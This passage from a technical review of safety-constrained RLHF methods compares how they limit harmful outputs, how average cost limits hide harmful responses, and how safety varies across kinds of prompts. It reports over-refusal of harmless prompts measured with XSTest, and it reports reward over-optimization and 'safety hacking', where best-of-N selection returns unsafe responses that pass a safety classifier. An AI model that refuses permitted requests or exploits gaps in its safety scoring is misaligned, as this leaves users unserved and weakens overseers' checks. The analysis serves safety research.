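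A developer could avoid relying on the zero point by testing for an improvement over the reference model, like the margin that Huang and colleagues use. The test would use the difference in cost between the two models' answers to each safety prompt.

Another remedy is to test the rate of harmful responses and correct for the judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a small set of responses labeled by people and a large set labeled by an automated judge. The human labels show how often the judge flags harmful responses (the true positive rate, TPR) and safe ones (the false positive rate, FPR). A limit of α on the true rate of harm then becomes a limit on the share of responses the judge flags:

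$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge flags 85% of harmful responses and 15% of safe ones, which is roughly the accuracy Dai and colleagues measured for their cost model. A model exactly at the limit would have 18.5% of its responses flagged. The test subtracts a margin from this figure to allow for chance, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 10,000 automated labels, 1,000 human labels and a 5% chance of error, the flagged share must be below about 16.5%, which corresponds to a true harmful rate of 2.2%.

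In this example, the developer would do better without the judge, since a test using only the 1,000 human labels could pass a model with a measured rate of up to 3.9%. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of safe responses, the cut-off would rise only to 4.1%. Feng and colleagues likewise find that their test beats direct human labeling only when the judge is good enough. They tried the test on several data sets, including one from Safe RLHF, and the results matched their theory. The human labels should cover a newly trained language model's own responses, since training may have changed the kinds of mistakes the cost model makes.

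### A final test or a held-out multiplier?

The two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues uses held-out data during training to adjust the multipliers. In HC-RLHF, the factors 4 and 2 set the strictness before training. If they are too low, the model fails the test and the developer has to train it again. If they are too high, the model may lose helpfulness unnecessarily. Adjusting a multiplier on held-out prompts would find the right strictness during training, but those prompts would then have influenced the model, so its average cost on them would slightly underestimate its cost on new prompts. A developer could use both methods, with one set of held-out prompts for the multiplier and another for the final test.

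No published RLHF method seems to set the multiplier from the policy's own behavior on held-out prompts. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* updates it on training prompts and uses a separate batch only for evaluation. Huang and colleagues calculate it from the reference model's responses before the policy changes.

The nearest equivalent is the best-of-N method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which calibrates the multiplier on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The method resamples the calibration data 10,000 times, recalculates the multiplier each time, and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results as a precaution. On Llama-3.2-3B, with limits between −3.5 and −4.25, the average cost was about 0.13 below the limit. But the language model stays frozen, so its weights cannot overfit, and overfitting is the problem Cotter and colleagues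 wanted to solve.

Safe RLHF could easily be changed to adjust its multiplier using held-out prompts. At each update, the policy would also answer a batch of these prompts, and the program would adjust the multiplier based on the average cost of the answers. It is less clear how much this would help. An RLHF policy has no fixed labels to memorize and sees each prompt only a few times, so its average cost may be nearly the same on training and held-out prompts. Measuring that difference in an ordinary Safe RLHF run would show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

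## What a limit on average cost leaves uncontrolled

The safety test in HC-RLHF can show that a model's average cost on new prompts is within its limit, but the average can be low while many responses are harmful. Suppose 80% of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and 20% have a cost of +8, and any response with a cost above zero counts as harmful. The average cost is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in five is harmful.

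An approval rate doesn't have this problem. Each applicant adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so one approval offsets exactly one refusal. Cost scores have no fixed range, so one response at −10 can offset ten at +1. The closest parallel in fairness research is the relaxed constraint that compares groups' average scores instead of their approval rates. One applicant with an extreme score could hide a large gap in decisions under that constraint, just as very safe responses can hide harmful ones under a limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, still uses the average limit.

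### Penalizing each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,c)\big].$$

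In the example above, the new average is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and making the safe responses safer doesn't lower it. The average reaches zero only if no response scores above zero, which is the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues originally wanted.

The weight λ starts at 1 and rises after each batch in proportion to the average of max(0, c). It never falls, because that average can't be negative. A language model gives every string of words some probability, so the average never reaches zero, and without a cap λ would grow forever. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. At the cap, RePO is ordinary RLHF with a fixed penalty for each harmful response, so it can make such responses very rare but can't rule them out.

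In each training step, the program separates safe responses, which have a cost of zero or less, from harmful ones, which have a cost above zero. It trains the model on the safe responses for helpfulness alone and on the harmful ones for helpfulness minus λ times cost.

To show that compensation happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In a related experiment that began with an average cost near zero, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF, but only a few were unsafe under RePO.

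The main comparison also included the stepwise method from 2024, which trains for reward and safety one after the other. The table gives the average cost and the share of safe responses according to Safe RLHF's cost model, and the share of safe responses according to GPT-4o. The two models judged responses to mostly different prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
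|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Stepwise | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | Stepwise | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

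The average cost of a model's responses can be well below the limit even when many of them are unsafe. In the Safe RLHF run on Llama, the average was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model scored 23% of the responses as unsafe.

The new penalty may not explain all of RePO's lead. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but on Llama they also trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. On Alpaca, they compared RePO with the first released Safe RLHF model, which other researchers had trained. RePO also reached a lower average cost in both comparisons, so giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit on average cost might have closed part of the gap.

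### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that compares the full distribution of a policy's costs with the reference model's. The new policy is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any percentile, such as the median or the 90th. A policy that made most responses safer but a few much worse would fail this test.

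RAD's actual constraint is weaker than this. If Q(q) is the cost at position q in the ranking, from 0 to 1, it requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

This adds up the improvements and leaves out every position where the new policy is worse. The table shows a policy that passes with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments.

| Position in the ranking | Reference cost | New cost | Contribution |
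|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | −2 | −15 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 |
| Next 30% | 2 | −15 | 0.3 × 17 = 5.1 |
| Highest 20% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

The total is 11.6, so the policy meets the constraint although its worst fifth has become far more harmful. Its average cost is −9.2, so it would fail a limit of −10 on the average. In general, the sum of the improvements is at least as large as the drop in the average. Every policy that lowers the average by κ therefore also satisfies the unweighted version of RAD, so that version is looser than a limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on how much the new policy worsens any part of the ranking, and that this amount typically approaches zero near convergence. Limiting the worsening directly would enforce dominance more reliably.

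RAD also has weighted versions that can control the worst responses by counting some positions more than others. One version counts only the most harmful 10%. The new policy in the table would fail this version because it doesn't improve there. Other versions use weights that rise gradually toward the harmful end.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven versions of RAD and compared the results with Safe RLHF, with average cost limited to −10. They used the cost model from training to count the safe responses. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the methods on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests not used in training.

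| Method | Safe (cost model) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
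| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

The equal-weight version did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the analysis above. The exponential and power versions have the most convincing leads on HarmBench, while the other differences are small relative to the variation between runs. These two versions were also about as helpful as Safe RLHF according to the reward model, but the version for the worst 10% was less helpful. As with HC-RLHF, part of any lead over Safe RLHF could come from the optimizer, since RAD used REINFORCE and Safe RLHF used PPO. Comparisons among the RAD versions avoid this problem, and they support giving more weight to the harmful end.

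### When scores improve and responses do not

RePO and RAD change how a program combines the cost model's scores, but both rely on those scores to measure harm. Training against a learned score tends to make it a worse measure. In the standard experiment, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) attributes to Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of human judges, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the smaller model. The smaller model's score almost always rises during training, while the gold score rises at first and then often falls. Larger reward models and more data reduce this over-optimization but don't eliminate it.

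Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a constraint as a remedy in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method as finding the "proxy point", the reward-model score beyond which further increases stop being useful, and then training the policy to reach that score but not exceed it. The 2025 paper's version trains the policy to stay close to the reference model while the reward reaches its target. Finding the proxy point requires a better judge than the reward model, and the paper used a gold model.

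A cost limit could work the same way if developers knew the score below which a lower cost no longer means less harm. None of the limits described so far, which range from 0.8 down to −12, was set by measuring that score. A limit that is too strict could therefore make the policy exploit the cost model's errors.

Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model between rounds, but this is only a partial remedy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

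Safety training shows signs of the same problem. Peng and colleagues had to scale their reward and cost terms carefully to keep the model from producing meaningless text that scored well. In their sample of 100 test prompts, the cost model rated 44% of Alpaca-7B's responses safe before training, and GPT-4o rated 48% safe. After Safe RLHF, the figures were 91% and 81%. The cost model had gone from slightly stricter than GPT-4o to more lenient, as we would expect from over-optimization. But the stepwise method, which learns from preference data without the cost model's scores, shows a slightly larger gap, 81% against 69%, so some of the difference must have another cause.

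The clearest recent evidence about safety scores comes from selecting among a model's responses, without fine-tuning. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that generates N responses, removes those that a safety classifier rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the chosen response passes the classifier but is unsafe.

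Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are unsafe but pass the classifier and have a higher reward than any safe response. If the system samples 100 responses, it returns an unsafe one at least 63% of the time, and if it samples 500, at least 99%. This can happen even when the classifier's average accuracy is excellent, because choosing the response with the highest reward selects the classifier's rare mistakes.

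Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful prompts with 256 responses each from Qwen2.5-7B. They used Llama Guard 3 to filter the responses, Safe RLHF's released reward model to rank them, and HarmBench's classifier to judge the result. With one response per prompt, 9.1% of those that passed the filter were unsafe. When the system chose among 256, the share rose to 13.4%. Most of these failures occurred when a safe response was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

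With a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidates and safety decisions were identical, so the whole difference came from how the two reward models ranked the candidates. Harm can therefore depend on the helpfulness score even when the safety score is fixed. RePO similarly maximizes reward among responses that the cost model scores as safe. Fine-tuning could make the problem worse by teaching the policy to produce the misjudged responses more often, though this experiment didn't measure that.

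### Does a fixed penalty certify safety?

Pandit and colleagues call their combination of a new safety classifier and a fixed penalty Certifiable Safe RLHF. They also trained policies with each change alone. The table gives the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Moving multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |

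Each change helped, and the two together raised the safe share by almost 30 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The new classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so violations are small numbers, and a multiplier with settings meant for larger scores may rise too slowly. That would make the moving multiplier look worse in the second row than it would with suitable settings. The prompts came from the group's own evaluation set, which resembles the classifier's training data.

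"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no response has a reward above R and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance ε of 0.05, λ must be at least 200. The proof assumes that the average reward is never negative. If rewards can go as low as −10, the required weight doubles to 400.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight. At a weight of 30, every response in one test scored as safe, but many lost much of their helpfulness. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, which PPO isn't guaranteed to reach. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, written to get around safety training, the classifier scored 14 of the trained model's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. The improvement is large, but it is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

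Even if its conditions all held, the theorem would limit only the average score. The classifier treats scores below 0.5 as safe, and an average limit of 0.5 would allow half of all responses to score 1 if the rest scored 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective enforces safety on average, but argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle by focusing it on the single worst violation. RePO avoids this focus by averaging the violations after removing the negative scores.

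Their own best-of-N method also penalizes each response separately. If at least one of the N candidates is within the limit and the weight is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee covers individual responses, but it applies to the classifier's score rather than to actual safety. A human expert judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 when the candidates and scores came from Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF's test comes closer to certifying a trained model, because it doesn't depend on how well training worked.

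### Uneven safety across kinds of prompts

For a language model, the counterpart of a protected group could be prompts about one kind of harm, in one language, or from one population of users. The evaluation of RePO provides evidence about kinds of harm. For models that started from Alpaca-7B, the table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Prompts | Number | Before training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
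|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Safe RLHF test set | 100 | 48% | 81% | 94% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 16% | 66% | 85% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16% | 22% | 49% |

Safe RLHF raised the share of safe responses by 51 points for malicious instructions but by only 6 for physical safety, a difference far too large to be chance. One physical-safety prompt asks for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. It contains no alarming words, so a safe response depends on recognizing that the advice is bad. RePO did better in every row, but about half of its physical-safety responses were still unsafe. Penalizing each harmful response can't help much if training includes few such prompts or the cost model fails to detect the harm. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on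 the last four sets because they doubted it would be accurate there.

Differences between languages can be even larger, as the compliance rates for English and Tajik in the previous section show.

Models also refuse too many harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, human evaluators found that Safe RLHF's model responded correctly to 221 and the model from Pandit and colleagues to 225, so each failed on about one in ten. People who use these words for work or study, such as nurses asking about overdoses or computer security students, probably get more unnecessary refusals than others. None of these studies measured refusals by user group.

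A single limit on average cost misses such differences partly because small groups hardly affect the average. If 95% of prompts have an average cost of −3 and the other 5% have an average cost of +10, the overall average is −2.35. Refusals also usually have a low cost, so unnecessary refusals in one group can offset harmful answers in another.

A single multiplier would cause differences even between groups of equal size. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the multiplier as a "shadow price" for harm, and the same multiplier applies to every group. For example, suppose two kinds of harmful prompt are equally common. For both, complying has a cost of 1 and refusing has a cost of −1, the reference model complies half the time, and β is 1. The reward for complying is 1 for the first kind and 3 for the second, and the reward for refusing is 0. A limit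 of 0 on the overall average cost gives a multiplier of 1. The best policy then complies with 27% of the first kind and 73% of the second, because complying with the second kind earns more reward. With a separate limit of 0 for each kind, the multipliers would be 0.5 and 1.5, and the policy would comply with half of each.

### Which fairness remedies could apply

Separate limits for each group are the simplest fairness remedy to transfer. A program can detect a prompt's language, and developers can sort prompts by topic. The groups should depend on the prompt, not the response. The denominator of a limit on harm among "responses about weapons" would change whenever the policy changed, which is the same reason the exponentiated-gradient reduction can't handle predictive parity. The number of limits would soon become a practical problem. With 14 kinds of harm and 10 languages, there are 140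 combinations, so a batch of 128 responses has less than one per combination on average. The program would have to average over many batches, so the multipliers would respond slowly.

Developers could also limit a rate instead of an average score. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the cost to be a smooth function, so each harmful response can have a cost of 1 and each safe one a cost of 0. A limit of 0.02 then means that at most 2% of responses may be harmful, and an extremely safe response offsets no more than a barely safe one. But making a very harmful response less harmful doesn't reduce the cost if it's still harmful. As a compromise based on the proxy-Lagrangian, developers could train the policy on the graded score and update the multiplier using the count of harmful responses.

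This would solve the averaging problem but not the proxy problem, because the count would still come from the cost model. A lender's records show who got a loan and which borrowers repaid, but whether a response is harmful is a judgment. The annotators' 82% agreement on safety labels leaves much more uncertainty than a 2% limit allows for. Developers also define harm differently. Pandit and colleagues label any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a correct answer to a computer security student could count as harmful under their rule and acceptable under another.

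Subgroup auditing depends heavily on these labels. An auditor could search for kinds of prompts whose responses have unusually high cost scores, and developers could add limits for them. But this search would miss prompts whose harmful responses the cost model fails to recognize, as may have happened with physical safety. To find those, the auditor would need human labels for a broad sample of responses, and could then look for kinds of prompts on which people and the cost model tend to disagree. Methods for uncertain group labels could help when a developer has to guess which population a user belongs to, but they also don't correct for errors in the measure of harm.

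Unnecessary refusals are easier to handle because it is usually obvious whether a model refused. A developer could write harmless questions, translate them into many languages or attach different descriptions of the user, and require similar refusal rates for every version. This is demographic parity applied to matched prompts, and people only need to agree that the questions are harmless. This test would be harder to apply to harmful requests, because one judge may count a partial answer as a refusal while another counts it as help.
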